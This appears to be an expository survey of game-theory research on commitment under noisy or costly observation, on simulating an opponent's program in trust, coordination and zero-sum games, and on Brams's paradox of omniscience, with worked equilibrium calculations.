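Bagwell's pure equilibrium describes inexperienced players fairly well when the noise is large enough to notice. With experience, leaders learned to commit, which they could do because followers mostly believed the reports in the envelopes. After a report of high output, followers in the noisy sessions chose medium in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in the pure equilibrium they would always choose it. According to Huck and Müller, the leaders who drifted away from high output in the session without noise seem to have been bored. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

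Followers had good reason to believe reports of medium output, because leaders chose medium often enough to make most of them true. In the session with 1% noise, 17 of 18 such reports were true, and in the five-round session with 10% noise, 46 of 48 were. In the mixed equilibrium, half would be false. The experiment came close to that only in its last rounds, which provide very little evidence about followers. In the final round at 1% noise, just one follower received a report of medium output. Huck and Müller therefore have better evidence that leaders keep their advantage than that people play van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium.

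### A fee instead of noise

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) replaces the noise with a fee for observing the leader's move, which makes the game equivalent to the simulation game. *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) studies the same setting in the laboratory.

With Bagwell's payoffs, the pure equilibrium again has both players producing medium, because Alice will not pay to confirm what she already expects.

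The mixed equilibrium also has a counterpart. Suppose Bob usually produces high output but produces medium with probability q. If Alice doesn't look, her best response is low output. If she looks and Bob has chosen medium, she can get 4 instead of 3, so the value of information is q, and she is indifferent about paying a fee of c when q = c. If she looks with probability p and otherwise produces low, Bob gets 5 from high output and 4p + 6(1 − p) from medium, which are equal when p = 1/2. In equilibrium, then, Bob breaks his commitment with probability c and Alice looks half of the time. This equilibrium exists for any fee up to 1/2.

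Bob gets 5 in this equilibrium, as much as he would if Alice could look for free. Alice gets 2 + c, so she benefits slightly from a higher fee, which makes Bob choose medium more often. She would still much prefer the equilibrium in which nobody looks and she gets 4.

*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) reports that Vardy studied two-player games with finitely many actions and showed that any positive fee for observing a commitment destroys its value in pure equilibria, while mixed equilibria restore that value if the fee is low enough. Theorem 5 of Kovařík and colleagues is a related result for games in which the follower also gains from the commitment.

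### When the mixed equilibrium is missing

The rescue depends on Bob's willingness to randomise, and Morgan and Várdy's paper describes a large class of games in which he never is.

In a contest, two players spend money to win a prize, and whoever spends more has the better chance. Suppose Alice and Bob are lobbying over a law that is worth 60 to Bob if it passes and 40 to Alice if it fails, and each wins with a probability equal to their share of the total spending. If they spend at the same time, Bob spends 14.4, Alice spends 9.6, and Bob nets 21.6 on average. If Bob goes first and Alice sees what he spends, he raises his spending to 22.5, which discourages her, and she cuts hers to 7.5. Bob then nets 22.5 on average, so commitment is worth 0.9 to him.

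If Alice has to pay anything at all to see Bob's spending, this gain disappears completely. Morgan and Várdy prove it as follows.

1. Alice has a single best level of spending, whether she has looked or is relying on her beliefs about Bob.
2. Suppose Bob expects her to look with some probability. His payoff is then a weighted average of what he gets if she looks and what he gets if she does not. Plotted against his spending, both are strictly concave, which means hill-shaped in such a way that any average of them also has one peak. If two levels of spending were equally good for him, a level between them would be better. He therefore has one best level and does not mix.
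3. Alice can work out what that level is, so she does not pay to see it.
4. Because she never looks, Bob cannot influence her by spending more, and both spend what they would have spent if they had moved at the same time.

Morgan and Várdy reach the same conclusion when the players choose whether to move early or late. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), they extend the result to many standard economic models, including those in which firms choose quantities from a continuous range or set prices for differentiated products. If there is a small fee for observing the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible.

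In the trust game, Bob can only cooperate or defect, so he can be indifferent between the two without preferring something in the middle. But he could be indifferent between two actions even if he could steal any amount. When Alice simulates him, she tolerates small thefts and walks out once the deal would leave her with a loss, so his payoff drops suddenly at that point instead of declining smoothly. His payoff therefore has two peaks, one at the largest theft she would accept and one at taking everything, and the right rate of simulation makes him indifferent between them. Alice gains nothing from this mixture, because the largest theft she would accept leaves her no money to pay the programmer. Morgan and Várdy's result therefore does not apply to the trust game, partly because the assistant offers Bob an honest option that he cannot adjust in his own favour.

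The result is different in tournaments, Morgan and Várdy's term for competitions in which the follower can pay to see what the leader's effort achieved, rather than the effort itself. In a long jump competition, for example, the second athlete sees how far the first one jumped, which depends partly on luck. Even if Alice can predict Bob's effort perfectly, she does not know the distance, so seeing it is worth something to her. If the fee is low enough, she pays it, and Bob's commitment keeps its full value. In lobbying, by contrast, it may be easy to find out what a pressure group has paid a lobbying firm, but nobody learns how well the money worked until the vote.

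Chance can therefore hurt Bob by introducing errors into Alice's report, which give her a reason to disregard it, or help him by making the result depend on luck, which gives her a reason to buy a report. The version of the trust game with two incompatible ways to cooperate is much like a tournament, because Alice pays to learn something about Bob that she could not have predicted.

### Mistakes and doubts

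The proof for contests assumes that Bob always finds his single best level of spending and that Alice is certain he will. Morgan and Vardy show that commitment regains its value under weaker assumptions about rationality, such as quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but never with certainty. Bob's errors make him somewhat unpredictable, so Alice can learn something by looking, and once she sometimes looks, he can influence her again.

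Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, turn this into a general argument. They say that commitment loses all its value only if the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do and treats that expectation as equivalent to an observed fact. In practice, Alice will usually have some doubt about Bob's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so she will be willing to pay something to observe his action.

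They illustrate the other half of the argument with a game in which chance decides whether Alice sees Bob's move, so she cannot choose to stop looking. Bob gets 7 if he commits and Alice gives way, 6 if neither does, and 10 if she gives way when he has not committed. In the pure equilibria, he commits if the probability that she sees his move is at least 3/4, and does not if it is 2/3 or less. Between these values there is no pure equilibrium. Partial observation is therefore enough for commitment, provided that Alice does not stop looking when she becomes confident.

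This is a good reason to doubt that a small fee destroys commitment entirely, but it doesn't show how large a fee Alice would accept because of her doubts. Suppose that in the trust game, the assistant malfunctions and takes the money 2% of the time even when Bob has told it to cooperate, and that a simulation would reveal this in advance. If Bob never defects on purpose, a report is worth 2 to Alice, which is 2% of the 100 she would otherwise lose. At a fee of 1, she always simulates, so Bob has no reason to defect deliberately. At a fee of 7, malfunctions alone don't justify simulating. Bob then defects on purpose about 5% of the time, which brings the total defection rate back to 7%. Occasional errors can therefore replace deliberate cheating as Alice's reason to simulate, but only when the fee is lower than the loss she expects from those errors.

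### Choosing how closely to look

In all of these models with a fee, Alice sees either everything or nothing, but many real observers can decide how much to spend on an investigation. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse therefore lets Alice, the follower in a contest, choose a precision τ between 0 and 1. With probability τ, she sees Bob's actual effort. Otherwise she sees a random draw from the efforts he might have chosen, and she cannot tell which she has seen. Greater precision costs more, and perfect precision is prohibitively expensive.

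If Alice can predict Bob's effort, she still has no reason to pay to observe it, and the outcome is the same as in the simultaneous contest. But Pelosse proves that when Bob, the leader, is the favourite to win, there is also a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. Bob's profit in this equilibrium is even higher than in a contest where Alice observes his effort for free, because he benefits from being observed imperfectly.

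This appears to contradict Morgan and Várdy's proof that a leader in a contest never wants to mix. Pelosse attributes the difference to the finer choice of precision, but the way Bob randomises also seems to matter. Normally a mixture cannot do better than the best action in it, so a player who mixes can switch to that action without losing anything. In Pelosse's model, Bob can hand his choice to a randomising device or a trusted third party, and Alice's false signals then follow the same probabilities as the device's choices. If he picks an effort himself, her false signals may follow a different pattern. Handing over the choice can therefore give him a higher payoff than any single effort he might pick. Bob is in a weaker position if he only intends to vary his effort and can change his mind at the last moment.

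## When the other player randomises in private

A randomising device inside Bob's program also changes what Alice can learn by simulating it. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simulation. Action simulation, the kind discussed so far, shows Alice the exact action the program will take, including the result of any coin it tosses. Strategy simulation shows her only the probability of each action. They consider strategy simulation more realistic, because a program may have a source of randomness that Alice cannot predict.

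In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Bob's program plays each move with probability one third. With strategy simulation, Alice learns only these probabilities, which don't help her. With action simulation, she learns which move the program is about to play, so she can beat it every time. But Bob could instead write three programs, one for each move, and roll a die in private to decide which to send. Alice can't simulate the die roll, but either kind of simulation reveals his move, because the program he sends contains no randomness.

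Only Bob's overall probabilities matter under action simulation, but under strategy simulation it also matters whether he randomises inside the program or when choosing which program to send.

Every equilibrium of the base game therefore survives at any positive fee. Bob can put his equilibrium probabilities into a single program, and Alice, who already expects those probabilities, would learn nothing by paying to simulate it. In the game with two cafés, action simulation at a low fee removed the equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Strategy simulation does not remove it, because Alice would learn only that Bob's program will toss a coin, which doesn't help her choose a café.

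### How cooperation unravels

The 2024 paper uses a trust game with slightly different payoffs, again in thousands of dollars, and a simulation fee of 2:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With action simulation, this game works like the earlier one. Bob defects 2% of the time, Alice simulates 80% of the time, and they get 17.6 and 20.

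Under strategy simulation, Bob cannot support the same equilibrium by writing one program that always cooperates and another that always defects, and sending the second 2% of the time. Alice would learn from her report which program she was facing, but Bob could do better than to send the one that always cooperates.

1. Suppose he replaces it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates this program, she learns that trusting it is worth 20 × 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = 18.8 to her, so she still trusts it. Bob now steals her money one time in a hundred without losing her trust.
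2. More generally, trusting a program that cooperates with probability x is worth 120x − 100 to Alice. She recovers her fee of 2 if x is at least 102/120, or 85%.
3. Bob can go lower still. By the time Alice reads the report, she has already paid the fee, and walking out won't bring it back. She therefore trusts any program for which 120x − 100 is at least zero, so Bob sets x to 100/120, or about 83.3%. If she trusts this program, he gets 33.3 on average instead of 20.
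4. Trusting it is worth exactly nothing to Alice, so simulating leaves her with −2. She would do better to walk out without simulating.
5. If she never simulates, Bob has no reason to cooperate at all, and they are back in the base game.

Bob cannot restore cooperation by sending a mixture of programs. If Alice simulates with any positive probability, a program that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time gives Bob a lower payoff than one that cooperates exactly 83.3% of the time. If a program cooperates less often than that, Alice walks out when she sees the report. Simulating therefore never raises her payoff, even before the fee, so no simulation equilibrium exists at any positive fee.

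Step 3 assumes that Alice trusts Bob when she is indifferent. If she walked out instead, Bob could win back her trust by cooperating slightly more often, and she would gain almost nothing from the change.

Action simulation prevents this because Alice sees what the program will do this time. A program that cooperates 83.3% of the time would lose her trust whenever it was about to defect. Bob also does worse under strategy simulation, where he gets nothing, than under action simulation, where he gets 20. He would be better off with a program that could not randomise, if he could prove this to Alice.

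Bob is behaving like any leader who can commit to probabilities. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which one of the leader's two actions gives a higher payoff than the other whatever the follower does. If the leader commits to playing that action with probability p, the leader gets 3 + p when p is below one half. Above one half, the follower switches to a different response and the leader gets only 1 + p. The best commitment is to play the action exactly half the time, which makes the follower indifferent and gives the leader 3.5, compared with 3 from always playing the other action and 2 without commitment.

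In the trust game, Alice is indifferent when she gains nothing by trusting, so once Bob can commit to probabilities, he may keep the whole gain for himself. The guarantee that cheap action simulation helps both players in generalised trust games therefore does not extend to strategy simulation.

Alice would come back if Bob bound himself to a subsidy that paid her fee of 2, plus 1, whenever she simulated. She would then always simulate, Bob would send the program that cooperates 83.3% of the time, and Alice would end up with 1 and Bob with 30.3. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that Bob could arrange this in practice, because Alice would be tempted to do a less thorough analysis and keep some of the money. The subsidy discussed earlier under action simulation has the same problem. Alice might instead bind herself in advance to reject programs that cooperate too rarely, but the model does not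 include this option.

### Partial trust

Suppose Alice now has a third option. She can secretly register her business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks, which reduces the profits but also limits what Bob's assistant can steal. The assistant can't tell whether she has done this.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
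| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bob's program cooperates with probability x, full trust is worth 120x − 100 to Alice and partial trust is worth 35x − 25. These are equal at x = 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper gives 88.3%, but the fraction printed beside it is missing part of its denominator.) Below this rate, Alice switches to partial trust if she has simulated, and Bob's average payoff falls from 29.4 to 11.8. He therefore stops at 88.2% rather than 83.3%. At 88.2%, either kind of trust is worth 5.9 to Alice, which is enough to cover a fee of 2.

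As before, Alice pays the fee only if Bob stays somewhat unpredictable, so he sometimes sends a program that always defects. In equilibrium, each player mixes between two options:

| | Bob's program cooperates 88.2% of the time | Bob's program always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts partially without simulating | 5.9, 11.8 | −25, 25 |
| Alice simulates | 3.9, 29.4 | −2, 0 |

Simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 2 each time, but it prevents a loss of 25 when Bob has sent the program that always defects. She is therefore indifferent between simulating and not simulating if he sends that program 2/25 = 8% of the time.

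If Alice simulates with probability p, Bob is indifferent when

29.4p + 11.8(1 − p) = 25(1 − p),

which gives p = 9/29, or about 31%. Alice trusts partially the rest of the time. On average, she gets 0.92 × 5.9 − 2, or about 3.4, and Bob gets 25 × 20/29, or about 17.2. Without simulation, both would get zero.

Neither player gains by doing anything else. Across both programs, Bob cooperates about 81% of the time, so Alice would lose 2.6 on average if she trusted him fully without simulating. Bob would get 14.3 by sending a program that cooperates only 71.4% of the time, the lowest rate at which Alice prefers partial trust to walking out, and 13.1 by sending one that always cooperates.

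Alice thus trusts Bob fully only when she has simulated his program and found that it usually cooperates. Without a simulation, she limits how much she risks. As with action simulation, a lower fee doesn't change how often she simulates but makes Bob send the always-defecting program less often. The equilibrium exists for fees up to about 4.8, where Alice's payoff reaches zero.

Both players would still prefer action simulation, which in this game would again give them 17.6 and 20. Bob's private randomness lowers Alice's payoff by about 14 and Bob's by almost 3.

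### When intermediate trust is useful

The result generalises to games in which Alice can choose among several degrees of trust. More trust must increase both players' payoffs if Bob cooperates, and increase Alice's loss and Bob's gain if he defects. Kovařík and colleagues prove that strategy simulation then creates an equilibrium better for both players than any in the base game, provided that simulating deducts little from Alice's payoff and the game meets two further conditions.

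The first condition is that some lower degree of trust offers Alice a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. In the example, the ratio is 10/25 = 0.4 for partial trust and 20/100 = 0.2 for full trust. Investing half as much money would not work, because Alice would gain 10 or lose 50 and the ratio would still be 0.2. She could get the same average payoffs by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out. All of these options are worth zero to her when Bob cooperates 83.3% of the time, so nothing stops him from lowering his rate to that point. Safer banks help because they reduce Alice's possible losses by more than they reduce her profits.

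The second condition is that Bob must earn enough from full trust, relative to his other payoffs, to want to keep it. Otherwise he might prefer to lower his cooperation rate until Alice was indifferent between partial trust and walking out. That would leave her with nothing to cover the fee, and cooperation would break down again.

The proof works the same way as the example. Bob usually sends a program that leaves Alice indifferent between full trust and the next-best degree of trust, but sometimes he sends one that always defects. Alice randomises between simulating and choosing the next-best degree of trust. The probability that Bob sends the always-defecting program is proportional to the fee, so Alice still earns a profit if the fee is low enough.

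### When Bob's program can see Alice's choice

Suppose Bob's assistant could see where Alice had registered her business. Bob could then write a program that always defects if she trusts it partially and cooperates 83.3% of the time if she trusts it fully. Partial trust would no longer protect her, full trust would be worth zero, and she would have no reason to simulate.

Strategy simulation fails in the same way in every game where Bob's program sees Alice's action before responding. The theorem assumes that Bob never chooses a response if another one would be better for both players. Among the remaining responses, any that is better for Bob is therefore worse for Alice.

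1. Bob can write a program that makes all of Alice's actions but one as unattractive as possible. This costs him nothing, because the responses that hurt her most are also the best ones for him.
2. For the remaining action, he offers her only as much as she could guarantee herself anyway. An Alice who simulates then has nothing better to do than choose it.
3. After the fee, she has less than she could have guaranteed herself without simulating, so she doesn't simulate.

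The plain trust game is a special case because Bob's choice affects the outcome only if Alice has trusted him. It therefore makes no difference whether his program sees her decision first. For the same reason, Alice's registration must be secret in the example with partial trust.

This secrecy differs from the kind that Kovařík and colleagues required in their 2023 paper, where Bob's program must not react to being simulated. Here, cooperation fails even if the program behaves in exactly the same way in a simulation and in the real game, because Bob can write a rule that covers everything Alice might do.

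### Trust combined with coordination

Alice may also want to simulate to learn which of several deals Bob is planning. In the game with two cafés, Bob could choose at random between a program that always goes to the first café and one that always goes to the second. If the fee is below 1/2, Alice simulates to find out where to go, and she gets 1 minus the fee while Bob gets 1. This is better than the 1/2 that each gets if both choose at random, but they could do as well or better by settling on one café in advance. In games that involve only coordination, strategy simulation can help players avoid missing each other but can't make both better off than in the best equilibrium of the base game.

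It can achieve more when the players also have a trust problem. The 2024 paper has an example with this structure, which one could picture as a choice between two cities. Alice and Bob each choose a city without consulting the other, and either of them can stay at home for a payoff of 1. A player who travels without meeting the other gets nothing. If they meet, they play a trust game:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
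|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| Alice walks out in the first city | 10, −99 | 10, −99 |
| Alice walks out in the second city | 9, −99 | 9, −99 |

Without simulation, Bob would defect if Alice trusted him, so she would walk out and he would lose 99. Bob therefore stays at home, and so does Alice.

With strategy simulation, Bob can again write programs that leave Alice indifferent between trusting and walking out. Such a program defects 10/119 of the time (8.4%) in the first city and 11/119 (9.2%) in the second. Alice does better in the first city, where she gets 10 rather than 9, and Bob does slightly better in the second, where he gets about 21.8 rather than 21.7.

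In equilibrium, Bob goes to the second city 2/9 of the time and to the first otherwise. If Alice doesn't simulate, she trusts him and goes to the first city. Simulating gains her 9 when Bob is going to the second city, so with a fee of 2, his 2/9 frequency makes her indifferent between simulating and not. Bob gets 21.7 from going to the first city, whether or not Alice simulates. Going to the second gives him slightly more if she simulates but nothing if she doesn't, so she must simulate about 99% of the time to keep him indifferent between the cities. Alice's payoff is 7.8 and Bob's is 21.7, compared with 1 each if they stay at home.

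Bob still takes as much as he can, but Alice can always get 9 or 10 by walking out once they have met. That is far more than she gets at home, and it leaves her enough to pay the fee. The threat of losing 99 also keeps Bob from defecting outright. The general theorem requires that the players prefer different trust games and that Bob loses enough when Alice walks out.

This equilibrium is fragile. If Bob went to the second city a little more than 2/9 of the time, Alice would always simulate, and he would then go there every time. Once she expected that, she would stop paying for simulations, Bob would defect if she trusted him, and both would end up staying at home.

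### Privacy

In the trust game, with or without the option of partial trust, both players do better with action simulation than with strategy simulation. The reverse is true if cooperation depends on Bob keeping a secret. Suppose that after a successful deal he has to put his profits in an account with a password, which he picks at random. Alice can learn the password through action simulation, but through strategy simulation she learns only that it is random.

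Kovařík and colleagues turn this into a game by letting Alice guess the password after the deal. If Bob has put x in the account, a correct guess pays her x + 1 and costs him x + 1. The extra unit represents her satisfaction and his annoyance. A wrong guess costs her 2(x + 1). With three equally likely passwords, guessing is worth

(x + 1)/3 − (2/3) × 2(x + 1) = −(x + 1)

to her on average, so she leaves the account alone.

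To prove that strategy simulation can help where action simulation does not, they add this stage to the game with partial trust. They also let either player refuse to take part, which is worse for both than Alice's option of walking out. If the fee for action simulation is low, Alice can simulate Bob to learn the password and steal the money. If Bob took part with a probability greater than the fee, she would always simulate, and he would do better to refuse. He therefore almost always refuses. With strategy simulation, his password stays safe, and the equilibrium with partial trust still gives both players a profit.

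So neither kind of simulation is better in every game. Private randomness lets Bob cheat Alice a little without losing her trust, but it also protects secrets he needs in order to deal with her at all.

### The difficulty of predicting whether simulation helps

Under strategy simulation, Bob can choose from infinitely many programs because he can set any probabilities. Kovařík and colleagues show that a finite list is enough to find every pair of payoffs that can arise in equilibrium. Bob's payoff varies linearly over each range of probabilities where Alice's best response stays the same, so he needs only the programs at the ends of each range. In the game with partial trust, three programs are enough: one that cooperates 88.2% of the time, one that cooperates 71.4% of the time and one that always defects. But the list can grow exponentially with the number of Bob's actions in the base game.

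They also prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the base game. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The problem is still NP-hard if the equilibrium only has to improve Alice's payoff, Bob's payoff, their total or the lower of the two.

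The proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard. Given a list of workers, a list of tasks and a record of who can do what, the problem is to decide whether there are k workers who can each do all of the same k tasks. The proof turns any instance of this problem into a game with three parts, in which the players get nothing unless they choose the same part.

- In the first part, Alice names a worker and Bob names a task, and each gets 1 if the worker can do the task. A player who names the same item more than 1/k of the time gives the other a chance to exploit this. An equilibrium that pays each of them 1 therefore exists only if the list contains the k workers and k tasks.
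- The other two parts are identical trust games in which Alice walks out at the slightest chance of defection, so Bob cannot lower his cooperation rate at all. With simulation, Bob chooses between them at random and always cooperates, and Alice always simulates to find out which one he has chosen. She gets 1 − c and he gets 1.

If the k workers and k tasks exist, the players can get 1 each without simulation, and simulation can't give either of them more. If they don't exist, no equilibrium without simulation gives either player more than zero, so low-cost simulation helps both. A fast method for telling whether simulation helps would therefore solve the workers-and-tasks problem.

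## Games where simulation hurts one or both players

Action simulation hurts Bob most obviously in zero-sum games, where each player wins exactly what the other loses. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of an unfair guessing game in which Bob picks a whole number from 1 to N and Alice tries to guess it. He pays her 1 if she is right, and she pays him 1 if she is wrong.

With ten numbers, both choose at random, so Alice is right one time in ten and loses 0.8 on average. If she simulates Bob, she always wins and gets 1 − c, so she always simulates when the fee c is below 1.8. Bob then goes from winning 0.8 to losing 1. At a fee of 1.5, only the programmer makes money, although Alice's average loss falls from 0.8 to 0.5 per game.

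Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games the option to simulate never hurts Alice and never helps Bob, whatever the fee. Alice can still play the strategy that guarantees her the payoff of the base game. If she simulates Bob, she picks the response that is best for her and therefore worst for him. He would do at least as well if she knew only the probabilities with which he chooses his actions, and even then he could not get more than in the base game.

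The part of this argument about Alice depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, her equilibrium payoff may be higher than what she can guarantee herself, so she could lose some of it.

### An option that Alice would rather not have

Kovařík and colleagues show this with what they call the commitment game:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
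| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left gives Bob one unit more than right whatever Alice does, so he plays left. Alice responds with down, which gives her 2 and Bob 1. If Bob could commit to a move that Alice sees before she chooses, he would choose right and she would respond with up, which would give her 1 and Bob 2. His commitment would hurt Alice in the same way that one firm's commitment hurts the other in Bagwell's example.

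Free simulation makes this commitment possible. Suppose Bob plays right. Alice gets 1 whether she simulates him or just plays up, so she is willing to do either. If she simulates at least half of the time, Bob has no reason to go back to left, which would give him 3 when she doesn't simulate but only 1 when she does.

The original equilibrium still exists, but it is not trembling-hand perfect, meaning that it breaks down if players might make small mistakes. If Bob is certain to play left, Alice can play down without simulating him. But if there is any chance that he will play right by mistake, she does better to simulate, which gets her 1 instead of 0 if he plays right and doesn't change her payoff if he plays left. Once she always simulates, he prefers right.

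At a positive fee below 2/3, the game has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays down, Bob plays left | 2 | 1 |
| Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, Bob usually plays right | 1 − c/2 | 2 |
| Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays down, Bob usually plays left | 2 − 2c | 1 |

In the last of these, Bob occasionally plays right in the hope that Alice is simulating him. Alice does worse in both equilibria with simulation than in the one without it.

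Subsidizing simulation makes Alice always simulate, which leaves only the outcome that Bob prefers. If someone pays her 0.5 each time she simulates, she ends up with 1.5 instead of 2. The subsidy hurts her because Bob expects her to accept it and simulate, so he plays right. Refusing the money doesn't help her, since Bob has already made his move.

### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams described a similar problem decades earlier, in work on games between people and an all-knowing God. *Belief in God* (Brams 1982) points out that making one player omniscient is equivalent to letting the other move first. If the opponent knows about a player's omniscience, it can therefore help or hurt that player. Brams cites "Mathematics and Theology", a 1980 article in *Mathematics Magazine* that appears to be the first statement of this paradox.

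In the main example in *Belief in God*, foreknowledge helps. God, in Bob's role, wants Alice to believe in him but would rather not reveal himself. Alice wants her belief to match the evidence. Staying hidden is better for God whatever she does, so he stays hidden and she doesn't believe. If Alice could foresee his choice, he would reveal himself and she would believe, an outcome both prefer. This game is much like the trust game.

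The paradox appears in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Alice drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, if Alice is omniscient and Bob knows it, he drives on. She foresees this and swerves, so he gets his best outcome and she gets her second worst. According to Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Chicken is one of six games vulnerable in this way, out of the 78 distinct two-by-two games in which both players strictly rank the four outcomes.

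*Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) defines the paradox as the perfect predictor doing worse than the player whose choice it predicts, judged by how each ranks the outcome. In the commitment game, Alice also does worse than she would have without simulation. In Chicken, whether simulation makes Alice worse off depends on what would have happened without it, because the game has one equilibrium in which Alice swerves and another in which Bob does.

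Brams and Kilgour also allow for mistaken predictions. Bob knows that Alice predicts his choice correctly with probability p and acts on her prediction. If the ranks in Chicken stand for payoffs, driving on gives him 4p + (1 − p) on average and swerving gives him 2p + 3(1 − p), so he drives on whenever her predictions are better than chance. But if a crash gave him −10 instead of 1, he would drive on only if she were right more than about 87% of the time. Below that level he would swerve, and Alice would usually foresee this and get her best outcome, so she can do better as a fairly good predictor than as a perfect one.

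Prediction can also help the predictor. Brams and Kilgour find eight other two-by-two games in which sufficiently accurate predictions lead to an outcome that both players prefer to the equilibrium without predictions.

Brams tried to resolve the paradox by changing the rules so that players can keep making moves and countermoves after their initial choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that this does not solve the original problem, because omniscience can still be a disadvantage in normal-form games, where each player chooses a strategy once.

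Alice is in a better position if she has to pay to simulate Bob than if she is omniscient and can't avoid knowing what he will do. In Chicken, the equilibrium where Alice drives on and Bob swerves survives at any positive simulation fee, as does any pure equilibrium. Omniscience corresponds instead to subsidised simulation.

### What a subsidy removes

A subsidy makes Bob the leader, so in Chicken it removes the equilibrium in which only he swerves and the mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. Whether this hurts Alice depends on which equilibrium they would otherwise have played.

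Kovařík and colleagues apply this to two other standard games. In Battle of the Sexes, Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Suppose each gets 2 if they both go to their own favourite, 1 if they both go to the other's, and nothing if they go separately. A subsidy removes the mixed equilibrium and the one at Alice's favourite event. In Stag Hunt, each gets 3 if both hunt a stag, 2 for hunting a hare, and nothing for hunting a stag alone. A subsidy removes the mixed equilibrium and the one in which both hunt hares, leaving the equilibrium that is best for both.

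The table shows Alice's payoff in each equilibrium and under subsidised simulation, leaving out the subsidy itself:

| | Her best equilibrium | Mixed equilibrium | Other pure equilibrium | With a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Kovařík and colleagues describe the mixed equilibria of games such as Chicken and Battle of the Sexes as worse for both players than either pure one. This is true of Battle of the Sexes but not of standard Chicken. A driver who mixes must expect the same payoff from both actions, and swerving gives 3 if the other driver swerves and 2 if not. The expected payoff is therefore more than 2, which is what Alice gets when Bob is sure to drive on. So a subsidy can't improve the outcome for Alice in Chicken, although the payment itself might make up for her loss. In Battle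 of the Sexes, a subsidy helps her if the players would otherwise have chosen at random.

### A password that Alice could steal

Simulation can also hurt both players. In the joint project game of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice invites Bob to found a company with her. The game is similar to the password example discussed under strategy simulation, but simpler. If Bob accepts, each gets 100. He then puts his share in an account protected by a random four-letter password, which Alice may try to guess. If she succeeds, she ends up with 200 and he ends up with −10. If she fails, she goes to prison and gets −999, while Bob gets 123, which is his share plus 23 for his satisfaction at her arrest.

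There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation Alice doesn't guess, Bob accepts, and both get 100. If she can simulate him, she learns the password and steals his money, gaining another 100. Bob therefore refuses when the simulation fee is zero.

When the fee is positive, Bob sometimes accepts, because if he always refused, Alice would have no reason to pay it. We assume that both get nothing if he refuses. Alice is indifferent about simulating when her possible gain of 100, multiplied by the probability that Bob accepts, equals the fee. At a fee of 1, he accepts 1% of the time, and she simulates ten times in eleven, which makes him indifferent between accepting and refusing. On average, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets nothing.

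For fees up to 100, Alice's average payoff in this equilibrium equals the fee, so she would prefer a higher fee even though she is the one who pays it. Above 100, stealing is no longer worthwhile, and both players get 100 again.

### A fee that is neither too low nor too high

A high simulation fee is better in the password game and a low one in the trust game. Kovařík and colleagues combine the two problems in a game where both players prefer an intermediate fee.

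If either player stays out, both get nothing. If both take part, Bob chooses between the joint project and a version of the unfair guessing game. In this version, the stakes are 150 and there are so many numbers that Alice almost always loses unless she simulates him.

- If simulation is impossible, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice stays out.
- If simulation is free, Alice would win the guessing game and steal the money from the joint project, so Bob stays out.
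- If the fee is 101, simulating isn't worthwhile for stealing, which gains Alice 100, but it is worthwhile in the guessing game, where it turns a loss of 150 into a win of 150.

At a fee of 101, Bob can therefore offer the joint project with little fear of theft, and Alice can take part with little fear of the guessing game. Let q be the probability that Bob chooses the guessing game. Before the fee, simulating gains Alice 100(1 − q) + 300q, which equals 101 when q = 1/200. (The paper gives 1/400, which doesn't match its payoffs.) To keep Bob from choosing the guessing game more often, Alice has to simulate about 26% of the time, which usually lets her find the password and steal his money. Even so, Alice gets 98.75 on average and Bob about 71. Kovařík and colleagues report a simulation rate of 25% and a payoff of 75 for Bob, which would be correct if a theft left him with 0 rather than −10.

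The same calculation for other fees gives these payoffs in the best equilibrium:

| Fee | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 101 | 98.75 | 71 |
| 140 | 50 | 71 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Both players staying out is also an equilibrium at every fee in the table, so choosing a good fee doesn't guarantee a good result.

Bob would benefit if the guessing game were riskier for him. If he stood to lose 300 instead of 150, Alice would need to simulate only 15% of the time to deter him from choosing that game. She would then rob him less often, and his average payoff would rise to about 84.

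### How hard it is to tell in advance

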